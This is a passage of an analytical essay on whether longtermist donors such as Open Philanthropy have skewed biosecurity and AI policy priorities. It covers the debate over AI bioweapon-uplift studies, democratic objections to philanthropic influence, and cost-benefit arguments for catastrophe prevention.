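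A later grant to NTI was specifically for global catastrophic biological risks. NTI announced it together with the arrival of Jaime Yassif, who, as Open Philanthropy's programme officer for biosecurity, had assessed the 2017 Johns Hopkins grant. Moves like hers are one way that funders and grantees come to share priorities.

### Research on AI and bioterrorism

Lentzos was concerned about which subjects researchers choose. Another complaint is that donor-funded research gave policymakers poor evidence. In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), an essay on LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn checked the sources behind a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The paper argued that some highly capable AI models may be too dangerous to release for anyone to download and modify, partly because they might help with biological weapons.

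1a3orn judged the evidence by two tests. It should show that an AI model gives people something they could not easily get from the internet or a textbook. It should also show that a lack of knowledge is a serious obstacle to making a biological weapon, since the main obstacle might instead be laboratory skill or access to materials.

1a3orn argued that none of the cited sources provided good evidence for the paper's conclusion. In one frequently cited experiment, students without advanced scientific training asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic and got alarming answers. But the experiment had no comparison group looking for the same information with a search engine, so it could not show that the chatbots had added anything. A second experiment, published while 1a3orn was writing, gave people with some training in biology an AI model without its safeguards, but it also had no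 comparison group. Anthropic had also warned of the danger, but outsiders could not see the data behind its warning.

Open Philanthropy had funded several of the organizations involved, including the Centre for the Governance of AI and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that employed two of the first experiment's authors. 1a3orn offered two explanations. Open Philanthropy might have sincerely wanted to know the answer, and its grantees made an unfortunate mistake in designing the experiments. Or it might have got "what they paid for", studies good enough to fill the footnotes of papers that had already reached their conclusion.

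Many readers accepted the criticism of the experiments without accepting the accusation. One author of the second experiment agreed that a search-engine group would have made it more rigorous and that the results did not show that existing open models increased the risk, but still expected future models to act as cheap expert tutors. Other readers pointed out that the policy paper did not propose banning existing open models and said in a footnote that it was not claiming they were already too risky. 1a3orn conceded that the essay should have paid more attention to the difference between current and future models, but thought the policy paper blurred that difference by describing models that might be far in the future while recommending steps for the present.

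A SecureBio employee, who disclosed being funded by Open Philanthropy, said that researchers on this subject sometimes withhold evidence because publishing it could help an attacker. 1a3orn replied that people who want laws passed on the basis of secret evidence must be above reproach in what they do publish, and should pay informed critics to work with them. Some effective altruists also thought their movement should take the accusation against its main funder seriously, and one commenter on *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism* argued that it would be wrong to "pass over it in silence".

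Open Philanthropy also funded less alarming research, which counts against the idea that it was buying a conclusion. A researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Open Philanthropy funded, argued in a paper that developing a biological weapon is a far greater obstacle than learning how to make one. 1a3orn cited the paper approvingly, but found no mention of it on LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum or the institute's own website. Even when a funder supports research on both sides, advocates can give a misleading picture by citing only the alarming work.

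#### Later experiments

Researchers have since run the comparisons that 1a3orn found missing. In 2024 RAND, another Open Philanthropy grantee, reported that teams planning a mock biological attack did not produce significantly better plans with AI than with the internet alone.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial. Researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models. For eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that resembled steps in building a virus, using materials chosen for safety. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

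The AI group did better on some other measures. It got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked, and a combined analysis estimated that AI made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI was a hindrance, to 2.62. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

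A pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), had employees with no laboratory experience insert DNA into bacteria and produce a protein fragment. It found no statistically significant benefit from AI, but it had only ten participants.

AI helps much more with work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models often did even better on their own, which suggests that people were not getting the most from them. In SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, models matched or outperformed biologists with PhDs on well-documented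 technical procedures but had mixed results on work that required creativity.

The funding of these studies doesn't fit the theory that donors always get the answer they want. SecureBio staff co-wrote Zhang and colleagues' study, which found a large effect, and helped with Hong and colleagues' trial, which did not. The Packard Foundation, the biosecurity grantmaker Sentinel Bio, and the Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI companies set up, funded Hong and colleagues. Sentinel Bio and the Forum each had a representative on the advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the trial's design.

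These trials used models from 2025, and companies have released much stronger ones since. In 2026 Anthropic reported that biologists with PhDs wrote significantly better plans for a biological catastrophe with Claude Mythos Preview than with the internet alone, though none of the plans was fully workable. The concern about future models now has much better support than in 2023. The earlier policy papers were still wrong to rely on experiments that could not have shown whether AI made a difference.

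Most of the biosecurity experts interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* were more concerned about skilled attackers than about novices. One of them, David Manheim, said that most of what should be done to reduce biological risk has nothing to do with AI. If he is right, donors could distort priorities within biosecurity by paying for too much work on chatbots and too little on basic defences. Coefficient is Transformer's main funder, so its money helped pay for publishing the sceptics' view.

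### Whether governments follow the donors

The best-documented case of a government acting on advice from a longtermist-funded biosecurity group involves the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, formerly the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense. The commission consists mainly of former senior politicians and officials. Open Philanthropy gave it $300,000 in 2015 and $1.8 million in 2016. The two-year grants that followed grew from $2.6 million in 2018 to $5.2 million in 2022, according to Open Philanthropy and Longterm Wiki. Including $2.97 million in 2020 and $4.6 million in 2024, the known total is more than $17 million.

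The panel's first report, in 2015, made 33 recommendations. By 2016, the House version of the annual defence bill and separate Senate legislation contained language that matched two of the report's three main proposals: a White House council to coordinate biodefence, and a national strategy. Open Philanthropy thought the panel deserved credit for this, but said Congress might have introduced similar legislation anyway. It also acknowledged that American biodefence goals only partly overlapped with its own, and that it did not know which recommendations the panel would pursue next.

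The national biodefence strategy that the Trump administration published in 2018 covered natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks. Even if the panel deserves full credit for the strategy, it did not lead the government to focus narrowly on engineered pandemics.

Donors have had less success in getting orders for synthetic DNA screened, one of their main goals in biosecurity. President Biden's executive order on AI would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screen their orders. President Trump revoked it and later promised wider rules. Transformer reported in early 2026 that the deadline for writing them had passed and that nobody was legally required to screen. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar had just introduced a bill to change this.

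#### Comparison with official lists of risks

Britain's National Risk Register allows a rough comparison between donors' priorities and a government's. For each risk, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a bad but plausible version of it, and score that scenario's likelihood and impact from one to five. The 2023 edition gave a pandemic the top score for impact and put its likelihood at between 5% and 25% over five years. Officials and donors therefore agree that pandemics are among the most serious risks. Officials rated a large chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack as much less likely, which is closer to Lentzos's view.

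The bigger difference is over AI. The 2023 register called it a "chronic" risk, meaning a long-term challenge rather than a sudden emergency, and gave it no score. In 2025, Coefficient's AI fund gave about five times as much as its biosecurity programme, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations favoured AI even more heavily. By the register's standards, these donors spend far too much on AI compared with pandemics.

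But the register is meant to help emergency planners prepare for the next few years, so it gives little weight to dangers that might grow over decades. Its highest impact score also has no upper limit, so a disaster that killed several thousand people in Britain could score the same as one that killed most of the population. A donor who cares mainly about the difference between those two disasters will learn little from the scores.

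Official risk lists can also be badly wrong or incomplete. Britain's public inquiry into COVID-19 concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its plans concentrated on influenza. In the United States, the Federal Emergency Management Agency's National Risk Index covers 18 natural hazards but not pandemics.

Another American list is much closer to the donors' own. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required an assessment of such risks, which RAND produced for the Department of Homeland Security in 2024. The assessment covers AI, asteroids, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. The resemblance only weakly supports the donors' judgement, because advocates who probably had longtermist funding had lobbied for the Act and RAND had received longtermist grants.

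### Whether attention to one risk takes it from another

The supply of experienced researchers, like officials' time, is limited in the short run. Suppose ten of a field's 100 researchers study catastrophic risks. If a donor hires away 20 of the other 90, ordinary work loses more than a fifth of its people. If the donor also pays to train 20 newcomers who go into ordinary work, the number of people recovers, but replacing the lost experience takes years. Lentzos's objection is therefore most serious soon after a large funder arrives, which is when she was writing.

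Open Philanthropy argued that disease surveillance, the distribution of drugs and vaccines, and emergency medical teams are needed in small outbreaks as well as global ones, and that acting early in a small outbreak can prevent a pandemic. This is convincing for those measures, but it doesn't apply to all the donors' work, since screening DNA orders will do nothing about seasonal flu.

There seems to be no documented case of a government department moving staff or money from ordinary risks to catastrophic ones after hearing from donor-funded advocates. The largest recent loss to ordinary preparedness in the United States had a different cause, the Trump administration's 2025 layoffs of nearly a quarter of the Department of Health and Human Services' staff. According to Transformer, the layoffs greatly reduced the capacity of the country's main public health agencies. The cuts also made the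 country more vulnerable to engineered pandemics.

#### Whether governments had neglected extreme risks

Donors mainly reply that governments already spend plenty on ordinary health and too little on the worst threats. In *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, a guide for donors, Ruhl argues that governments and traditional philanthropists spend billions on public health and health security but "disproportionately neglect the most high-consequence threats", even after COVID-19. Ruhl managed Founders Pledge's catastrophic risk fund and later joined Open Philanthropy's biosecurity team.

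This reply is only partly right about the years before longtermist money arrived, because governments and their advisers were thinking about deliberate epidemics a decade before Open Philanthropy's first biodefence grants. The American government spent heavily on biodefence after the anthrax attacks of 2001, and Open Philanthropy itself listed "large amounts of government spending" as a feature of the field. In 2005 the Johns Hopkins center ran an exercise in which former senior officials played heads of state during a smallpox attack.

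In 2017, Open Philanthropy saw a narrower gap, with little independent research or advocacy on biosecurity policy and almost no recent work on biological catastrophes of global scale. A survey of the field's funding, *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy*, also found little philanthropic money for policy advocacy. The donors have a good case that this particular work was neglected, but neglect alone doesn't show that it deserved more, because some subjects get little attention for good reason.

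Whether donor money skewed the choice of risks depends largely on how likely a catastrophe is. Suppose Snyder-Beattie's lower figure is right, and there is a 1% chance of a biological catastrophe killing everyone over the next 50 years. That is 0.02% a year, and 0.02% of 8 billion people is 1.6 million expected deaths a year, somewhat more than tuberculosis causes. A government would then have reason to take the risk very seriously even if it gave no weight to future generations. If the real chance is a hundred times smaller, the figure drops to 16,000 expected deaths a year, and Lentzos's priorities look more sensible.

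Other estimates fall in between. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* estimates around 100,000 expected deaths a year from openly releasing AI models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. Most of those deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19. The essay calls the estimate quite uncertain, because it depends heavily on how many reasonably competent bioterrorists there are.

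Past biological attacks are too few to help much in choosing between such numbers. Steph Batalis, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen in history. Experts surveyed by the Johns Hopkins center in 2015, before Open Philanthropy had given the center any money, disagreed considerably about the likelihood of an attack.

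## Whether private donors may legitimately set public priorities

Experts disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is, but governments still have to decide how much attention to give it. Critics hold that rich donors should not have an outsized say in such decisions, even if they are right about the danger. This objection is strong when donors pay for lobbying and weaker when they pay for research and trials that officials and voters can judge. Donors can't answer this objection by claiming to speak for future people, because nobody has authorized them to do so. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis is a better argument for the policies they want, but it doesn't justify their influence.

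### The democratic objection

The objection has three premises:

- Citizens of a democracy have a claim to equal opportunity for political influence.
- Large gifts to policy advocacy give a donor far more opportunity than other citizens have.
- A donor's good aims do not cancel the other citizens' claim.

If all three are true, a large gift to advocacy wrongs other citizens in one respect, even if it leads to a better policy. The gift may still be right overall, since a good enough policy could outweigh the wrong.

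People can have equal opportunity for political influence without having equal influence. A retired nurse who writes to her member of parliament every week will have more influence than a neighbour who never writes, but the neighbour has no complaint, because he could have written too. He does have a complaint against a donor who gains influence by giving a think tank $1 million, because he could not have done the same.

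Some people reject the claim to an equal opportunity to influence policy. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in Boston Review's *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy*, has suggested that "we would do better if foundations had more influence over public policy". On this view, influence should go to whoever will use it well. Donors' influence is then justified only if they are right, and voters have no agreed way to check that in advance.

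Others accept the claim but doubt that donors have much power. The forum essay *Are billionaire philanthropists effective in their altruism* reports the defenders' argument that the American federal budget in 2024, at almost $7 trillion, was about 400 times what the top 50 donors gave. This would be a good answer if donors were trying to replace government programmes, but advocacy costs much less. If hardly any legislators employ an AI specialist, a donor who spends $5 million on AI briefings may supply much of what officials hear on the subject.

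This objection differs from ordinary complaints about corruption because it grants that donors have good aims. The political theorist Emma Saunders-Hastings argued in *Plutocratic Philanthropy* (2018) that the rich can have undemocratic influence even when their motives are public-spirited, and even when their money bypasses formal political institutions. On her view, a donor who loses money campaigning for pandemic preparedness may still have undemocratic influence, though the donor is not corrupt.

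### Reich, Saunders-Hastings and Lechterman

Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist who wrote *Just Giving* (2018), objects mainly to the foundation as an institution. In *Repugnant to the Very Idea of a Democratic Society?*, he calls foundations "institutional oddities" because they have little accountability, can follow a donor's wishes forever and receive generous tax subsidies. One critic compared setting up a foundation to buying an expensive car, since both are ways for people to spend their own money. Reich replied that the government doesn't give tax relief on cars.

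Saunders-Hastings is more concerned with the relationships that gifts create. In a podcast interview about her book *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (Prindle Institute for Ethics, *Emma Saunders-Hastings*, 2022), she describes two harms that can occur even when a gift does good. Donors can take control of matters that citizens should decide together. They can also treat the people they help paternalistically, by expecting them to defer to the donor's idea of what is good for them.

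Her main example of lost control comes from American schools. The Gates Foundation offered to help states apply for federal education grants if the states could show that their plans matched the foundation's priorities for reform. Nobody took a bribe, and the officials presumably wanted more money for their schools. But the states' priorities then depended partly on what a rich donor preferred. An essay in The Philosopher makes the related complaint that effective altruists and longtermists mostly regard power as a benign tool for helping people.

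Some critics urged effective altruists to spend less on bed nets and more on political reform. In *The Effective Altruist's Political Problem*, the philosopher Theodore Lechterman (2020) took their criticism seriously but warned that they "should be careful what they wish for", because money for political reform can also drown out other people. He treats donor-funded advocacy as an unfair way to win an argument. Freiman (2025), in *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?*, argues that the critics were mistaken.

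Lechterman builds on the philosopher Daniel Viehoff's idea that treating people fairly in a debate means setting aside arbitrary advantages over them. Shouting down opponents at a town meeting would be wrong because a loud voice doesn't make an opinion more credible, and neither does wealth. Someone who uses wealth to win a political argument treats opponents as obstacles to overcome instead of equals to reason with.

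He also uses school reform as an example. In the late 1990s, leaders of several large American foundations came to favor similar reforms, including more competition between schools and more evaluation by performance. They set up advocacy groups, lobbied officials, helped to elect sympathetic ones, and gave poor schools money with conditions attached. In surveys, ordinary Americans supported such reforms much less than the rich did, but opponents had no comparable money or organizations. Longtermist donors use similar methods, since they also fund a network of advocates with similar views. The parallel is weaker on public opinion, because there seems to be no comparable evidence that most people oppose preparing for catastrophes.

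The three theorists would ask different questions about the same gift. Suppose a donor gives $5 million, without conditions, to a think tank that campaigns to require licences for AI developers. For Reich, it matters whether taxpayers subsidized the gift and whether the campaign offers a new idea that the public can accept or reject. Saunders-Hastings would find the gift less troubling than one with conditions, but would still ask whether the people affected had a say. For Lechterman, the donor's conditions matter less than the other side's budget. The gift may be unfair to opponents of licences if they have only $50,000, even if the donor never speaks to the think tank again, but it may make the debate fairer if they have $50 million.

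Lechterman's version fits donor-funded advocacy best, because donors can influence governments just by choosing whom to fund. For example, a donor who funds only people who already favour licences does not need to attach conditions to the grants.

None of the three wants to abolish philanthropy. Lechterman (2022) thinks democracies need it for two reasons, set out in *The Tyranny of Generosity and How we Can Tame it*. Majorities and minorities disagree about which public goods are worth having, and donations let minorities pay for some that the majority won't fund. Campaign groups and other associations also need money that the government doesn't control, or they could not safely criticize it.

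But he argues that matters of basic justice, such as basic education and police protection, should remain under public control. Protection from epidemics and war seems to belong in the same category. If so, a donor who ran a national respirator stockpile indefinitely would be taking over the state's job. Campaigning for the state to build one would not do that, but it would still raise his other worry, about unequal means of persuasion.

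Saunders-Hastings doubts that anyone can list in advance which matters are public, because she thinks this depends partly on whether the people affected come to see them as public problems. In an exchange with Lechterman over his book *The Tyranny of Generosity* and her own, she also asks how far his ideal division of labour applies to real democracies, where powerful economic interests often capture institutions. If a government is already unresponsive to its citizens, a donor who influences it may take little control away from them.

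#### Donors from other countries

Lechterman is especially concerned about advocacy across borders. He argues that people who must live with a policy should have more say over it than outsiders, yet they often have less money to influence it. His examples are poor countries, but the principle also applies to Britain, where an Estonian programmer and an American couple have helped fund organizations that advise officials. British voters can't remove these donors, who won't pay British taxes for the policies they support.

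Catastrophic risk complicates this argument, because a virus that escapes from a British laboratory could kill people in Estonia. The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to have a voice in it, and Saunders-Hastings and Reich apply it to philanthropy in *Philanthropy and the All-Affected Principle*. The principle would give Jaan Tallinn some claim to be heard on British laboratory safety. But it would give every other Estonian the same claim, so it doesn't support giving him a larger voice because he is rich.

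### Foundations as a source of discovery

The strongest defence of foundations comes from Reich himself. A summary of *Just Giving* from Stanford University describes "discovery" as the proper goal of foundations, meaning innovation over a long period that helps a democracy to experiment. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies rarely pay for things that benefit everyone but earn no profit.
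2. Elected politicians can pay for them, but they face voters every few years and have good reason to avoid projects that may fail or take decades to work.
3. Foundations answer to neither customers nor voters, so they can take risks and wait.
4. When an experiment succeeds, citizens and officials can decide whether to adopt it.

Foundations are therefore useful because of the same lack of accountability that made them look undemocratic. Reich adds that politicians sometimes interfere with public funding for unpopular work. He cites the anger over a publicly funded award for the photograph *Piss Christ* and a Senate vote to end nearly all National Science Foundation support for political science research.

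The argument applies unusually well to catastrophic risk. Politicians get little credit for preventing a pandemic, because voters never see it. Open Philanthropy, for example, supports the Nucleic Acid Observatory, which looks for new pathogens in wastewater. A version covering the whole United States would cost an estimated $18.4 billion to set up and $10.4 billion a year to run, which only a government could afford. The donor can pay to find out whether the method works, and Congress can then decide whether a national system is worth the money.

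The political theorist Eric Beerbohm, a critic of Reich, agrees with him in Boston Review's *Perpetual Giving Machines* that foundations can look further ahead than legislators who pass one stopgap budget after another. But he thinks the argument may not justify letting foundations last forever, as many can, because an experiment needs decades at most. Or it may justify too much, because a foundation that keeps providing something useful can displace the government that ought to provide it.

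Saunders-Hastings asks why the rich should be the ones to experiment. In Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*, she writes that the public should treat the idea that the rich are uniquely suited to look after their fellow citizens with "the deepest suspicion". She also doubts that governments under-represent the views of the rich, so she sees little reason to use rich people's foundations as a counterweight.

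#### Experiments and advocacy

Reich thinks his discovery argument for foundations can cover policy advocacy. He wrote that if foundations generate new policies that later "win the approval of citizens and public officials", this fits his defence. A defender of longtermist donors could add that an experiment is useless if nobody tells the government about it.

But the defence relies on citizens and officials judging the experiment for themselves. Suppose a donor funds a trial of DNA screening, the researchers who evaluate it, the think tank that recommends it to Congress and a fellow in the office that drafts the bill. Officials may then approve of the policy largely because of work the donor paid for. Their approval is much weaker evidence that the policy is good than if they had heard from independent evaluators and well-funded opponents.

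Failed experiments also provide different lessons from failed lobbying campaigns. If an experimental wastewater monitor misses an outbreak, everyone can learn from the failure. If a lobbying campaign fails, the donor learns that legislators weren't persuaded, but learns little about whether the policy would have worked. If the campaign succeeds, the government tests the policy on the whole country.

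The discovery argument therefore justifies paying for trials, basic research and published proposals, and probably for explaining them to officials. It does little to justify repeated lobbying for a settled position. Much of what longtermist donors fund falls between the two. RAND's work on the 2023 executive order, for example, combined technical research with advice about what the government should require.

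Reich acknowledged that he didn't know whether foundations actually deliver discovery. He also doubted that concern for reputation was a good way to hold them accountable, because a foundation seeking public approval will avoid risks. In 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from several subjects, partly to protect Dustin Moskovitz's attention and political influence, which suggests that a living donor can feel some of the same pressures as a politician.

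### Whether donors can speak for future people

Longtermists also answer the democratic objection by arguing that future generations can't vote, so their interests affect elections only if present voters happen to care about them. A donor who campaigns against extinction might therefore be representing those future people.

Representatives normally have authority because the people they represent chose them and can remove them. Future people can do neither, so any authority to speak for them has to come from people alive now. A court can appoint a guardian for a child too young to choose one, and the Welsh government appoints a Future Generations Commissioner under a 2015 Act, but nobody has appointed Moskovitz or Tallinn to a similar role.

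Even official representatives for future people are controversial. Gregory and Maheshwari object to institutions that claim legitimacy from representing people who don't exist, possibly trillions of them. They also dispute the claim, which they attribute to Schmidt and Barrett (2025), that democracies can give great weight to long-term effects when designing institutions without becoming less democratic.

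If representing people gave a donor extra standing, a donor who claimed to speak for trillions of future people would outrank every elected government on Earth. Other people could also claim to speak for them and disagree about what they need. One donor may believe that future people need slower AI development, another faster economic growth, and a third deeper cuts in carbon emissions, and no future person can say which donor is right.

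A donor who claims to represent future people faces a further difficulty when the risk is extinction, because those people will never exist if humanity dies out. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who is never born can have an interest in being born. Those who think not can still believe that extinction would be terrible, because it would kill everyone alive and end everything earlier generations built, but neither reason requires anyone to represent future people.

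Citizens campaign for animals, foreign refugees and young children without any authorization from them, so the lack of authorization from future people doesn't rule out arguing on their behalf. The most defensible position is that donors may make such arguments and other citizens should take them seriously, but making them doesn't entitle anyone to more political influence. A poor citizen who cares about future generations has as good a claim to speak for them as a wealthy donor does.

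### The case without longtermism

In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* (2024), Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments can justify spending much more to prevent catastrophes without considering the far future. The paper lists Shulman as an adviser to Open Philanthropy and Thornley as a member of the Global Priorities Institute, which Open Philanthropy funded. The argument therefore comes from people with ties to the donors, but readers can check every step of the arithmetic.

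When a safety rule would prevent deaths, American agencies routinely compare its cost with the value of preventing those deaths. They estimate that value from what people will pay to avoid small risks, for example by studying how much more employers pay for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $7 million to prevent one expected death, an amount economists call the value of a statistical life.

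Shulman and Thornley apply the method to a ten-year package of measures, including vaccine research, better protective equipment, a national Nucleic Acid Observatory and research on AI safety:

1. They start with Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years, which are 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, so the chance of at least one is about 17%.
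2. If the risk is the same in every decade, it is about 1.85% over the next ten years.
3. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. With a world population below 9 billion, each person would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in it.
4. They assume that the package reduces the ten-year risk by 0.1 percentage points, from 1.85% to 1.75%. This lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points. For 330 million Americans, that prevents 181,500 expected deaths.
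5. At $7 million each, the lowest value the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
6. They assume that the benefit arrives only after ten years and discount it by 7% a year. $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ is about $646 billion.
7. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion, and assume that the government pays it all at the start.

The benefit is therefore about 1.6 times the cost. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive. The calculation leaves out foreigners' lives and the value of preventing smaller disasters.

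The 0.1-point reduction is the least certain of these numbers. Shulman and Thornley call it a low bar but don't derive it from evidence about each measure. The package breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 points if their other assumptions are unchanged.

The result also depends on how large the risk is to begin with. If Ord's estimates are ten times too high and the package removes the same fraction of the risk, the benefit falls to about $65 billion, far below the cost. Shulman and Thornley's best guess is a larger reduction of 0.5 percentage points. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefit is over 20 times the cost. It would still be about twice the cost if the risk were a tenth as large.

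They also argue for spending on pandemic prevention without relying on Ord. One estimate puts the American cost of COVID-19 at $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad happens about once a century, the yearly risk is about 1%. Reducing it to 0.8% would be worth 0.2% of $16 trillion, or $32 billion a year. The pandemic measures in the package would cost about $30 billion a year. This is the most persuasive part of the case, since it relies on a disaster that has already happened.

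There is no similar record for AI, which receives most of the donors' money, but AI safety accounts for only about $10 billion of the package. On the conservative assumptions above, that spending would pay for itself if it reduced the ten-year risk of catastrophe by about 1.5 in 100,000. An official who thinks AI poses even a modest danger could support spending on that scale, while one who thinks the danger is imaginary would not.

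#### How much longtermism governments should accept

Shulman and Thornley don't want governments to adopt strong longtermism. If it would be an overwhelming loss for future generations never to exist, almost any sacrifice today could be worth a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. A government that believed this might cut pensions and medical care to build underground colonies, or pay researchers large salaries to stop developing slightly risky technologies. Shulman and Thornley call such a policy "democratically unacceptable", meaning that a democratic government could not adopt it without losing its citizens' support.

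Shulman and Thornley give longtermism a smaller role. Citizens are sometimes willing to pay for things that benefit other people, and American agencies have occasionally taken this into account. The Department of Justice, for example, considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans would give an average of $5 a year to protect humanity's distant future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could rebuild. Shulman and Thornley say longtermists may try to persuade people to pay more but should not lobby, even in private, for spending beyond what citizens support.

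This is a good answer to the fear that donors want to impose an extreme philosophy on everyone else. It also gives critics a useful test, because they can check whether a grantee's proposal would pass an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. It is a less complete answer to the democratic objection. Many neglected policies would pass the same analysis, and a donor who pays advocates for one of them gives it an advantage over the rest, because citizens who prefer another neglected policy have no similar backer. Shulman and Thornley want people who are willing to take on the burden of putting catastrophes on the political agenda to do so, since ordinary citizens and politicians have little incentive to.

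### What the public wants

If most people want governments to do more about catastrophes, donors look less like an elite imposing its own priorities. The available survey evidence covers moral opinions more than policies or budgets, so it only partly supports the donors.

The most relevant study is by Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber (2019), who surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. They judged which difference in badness was greater, the one between the first and second outcomes or the one between the second and third. People who consider extinction uniquely bad say the second difference is greater, because only extinction rules out recovery.

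According to Shulman and Thornley's summary, only 23% of respondents considered extinction uniquely bad when given no further prompt. The figure rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. In a separate survey by Caviola and colleagues (2022), respondents tended to judge that creating happy people is good.

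Longtermists can cite these results as evidence that people come to agree with them after a moment's thought. A sceptic can reply that an opinion which moves from 23% to 77% when the question changes is too unstable to count as a mandate. The sceptic's reading is safer for policy, because the 77% were asked to assume a wonderful future that nobody can guarantee. The 23% figure also doesn't show that the other respondents are indifferent to extinction, since someone can want to prevent it and still think the first 80% of deaths account for most of the harm.

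None of these questions asked people what they would give up. A voter may agree that the government should prevent pandemics but refuse to pay another $100 a year in tax. A better survey would give respondents a fixed budget and ask them to divide it among catastrophe prevention, hospitals, schools and other services. It would also help if organizations without a stake in the answer ran the survey, since donors already fund a group that commissions polls on AI and takes the results to lawmakers.

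### A donor who wants what voters want

Suppose 70% of voters want a national stockpile of respirators, and a donor pays for the campaign that persuades the government to build one. The donor has only helped a majority get what it wanted. Most people would find this much less objectionable than the campaign for school reform.

But voters usually want many more things than a government has time for. If ten proposals each have 70% support and a legislature can pass two of them this year, each has a 20% chance when nobody campaigns. If the donor's campaign raises the stockpile's chance to 80%, the chance for each of the other nine falls to about 13%. Everyone whose first choice was one of those nine has lost something, even though the donor backed a popular policy. A poll on the stockpile alone would not reveal this loss.

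Public support therefore weakens the objection without removing it. It weakens the objection most when a policy would benefit nearly everyone a little but nobody enough to campaign for it. Shulman and Thornley point out that reducing catastrophic risk is like this, because many people would benefit from a safer world but few would benefit from working for one. In such cases, a donor may bring the government's priorities closer to the ones citizens would choose.

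Donors can also create the public support they later cite. If a foundation spends five years warning the public about engineered viruses, a poll in the sixth year will partly measure the effect of that campaign. Open persuasion is a normal part of democracy, and voters persuaded by an argument have still made up their own minds, but the poll can't show that the donor was following the public.

In his exchange with Saunders-Hastings, Lechterman raised the possibility that voters have accepted donor influence by not electing politicians who would restrict it. She replied that a national election is too imprecise to show such consent, especially when the communities affected by philanthropy have complained about it. Her reply applies to donor-funded AI fellowships, since hardly any voters chose a candidate because of a view about them.

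Reich wondered whether Diane Ravitch, who criticized the foundations behind school reform, would have celebrated them if they had promoted policies she favoured. By the same test, someone who objects to Open Philanthropy's money in AI policy but welcomes a billionaire's money for climate policy probably disagrees with the donor's priorities more than with donor influence.

### Democratic remedies

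#### Changing how people give

Saunders-Hastings proposes limiting tax relief to unrestricted gifts. Recipients would be freer to choose their own projects, and donors who wanted control would get no public subsidy for it. This would probably change little in AI policy, where donors can choose groups whose leaders already share their views.

Lechterman's proposal is more radical. Every citizen would receive a voucher to give to a nonprofit, which would exchange it for public money. Groups that campaign or try to shape public debate could accept only vouchers, not cash. People could buy extra vouchers, but the price would rise with each one.

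Suppose, for illustration, that each voucher is worth $100 to the recipient, and that a donor pays $100 for the first extra voucher, $200 for the second, $300 for the third and so on. Ten extra vouchers would cost the donor $5,500 and give the recipient $1,000. A thousand would cost about $50 million and give the recipient $100,000. A billionaire could still have more influence than other people, but could not fund most of a field.

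The voucher scheme would answer the democratic objection better than any other remedy here. It would also transform work on catastrophic risk, which relies heavily on a few donors. Advocacy groups would have to persuade many ordinary citizens to give them vouchers, and some would close. Longtermists would see those closures as a serious loss, because people tend to neglect rare disasters. Lechterman could answer that advocates who want public action should be able to win public support. Courts in the United States might well strike the scheme down, since the Supreme Court has rejected limits on independent political spending.

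#### Public grants

Saunders-Hastings also suggests that governments reduce tax relief for foundations and use the extra revenue to fund a public contest. Anyone could propose a project for the public good, and a jury or a lottery would award grants of $10 million or $50 million. Reich thought the national funding bodies for science and the humanities already do this. That is true of grants awarded by expert panels, but a lottery would be harder for either officials or billionaires to control.

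Public money creates a different kind of dependence. A group that relies on government funding may hesitate to criticize the government's pandemic plan, which is one reason Lechterman wants campaign groups to have private income. Advocates funded by both public and private money would depend less on either.

#### Citizens' assemblies

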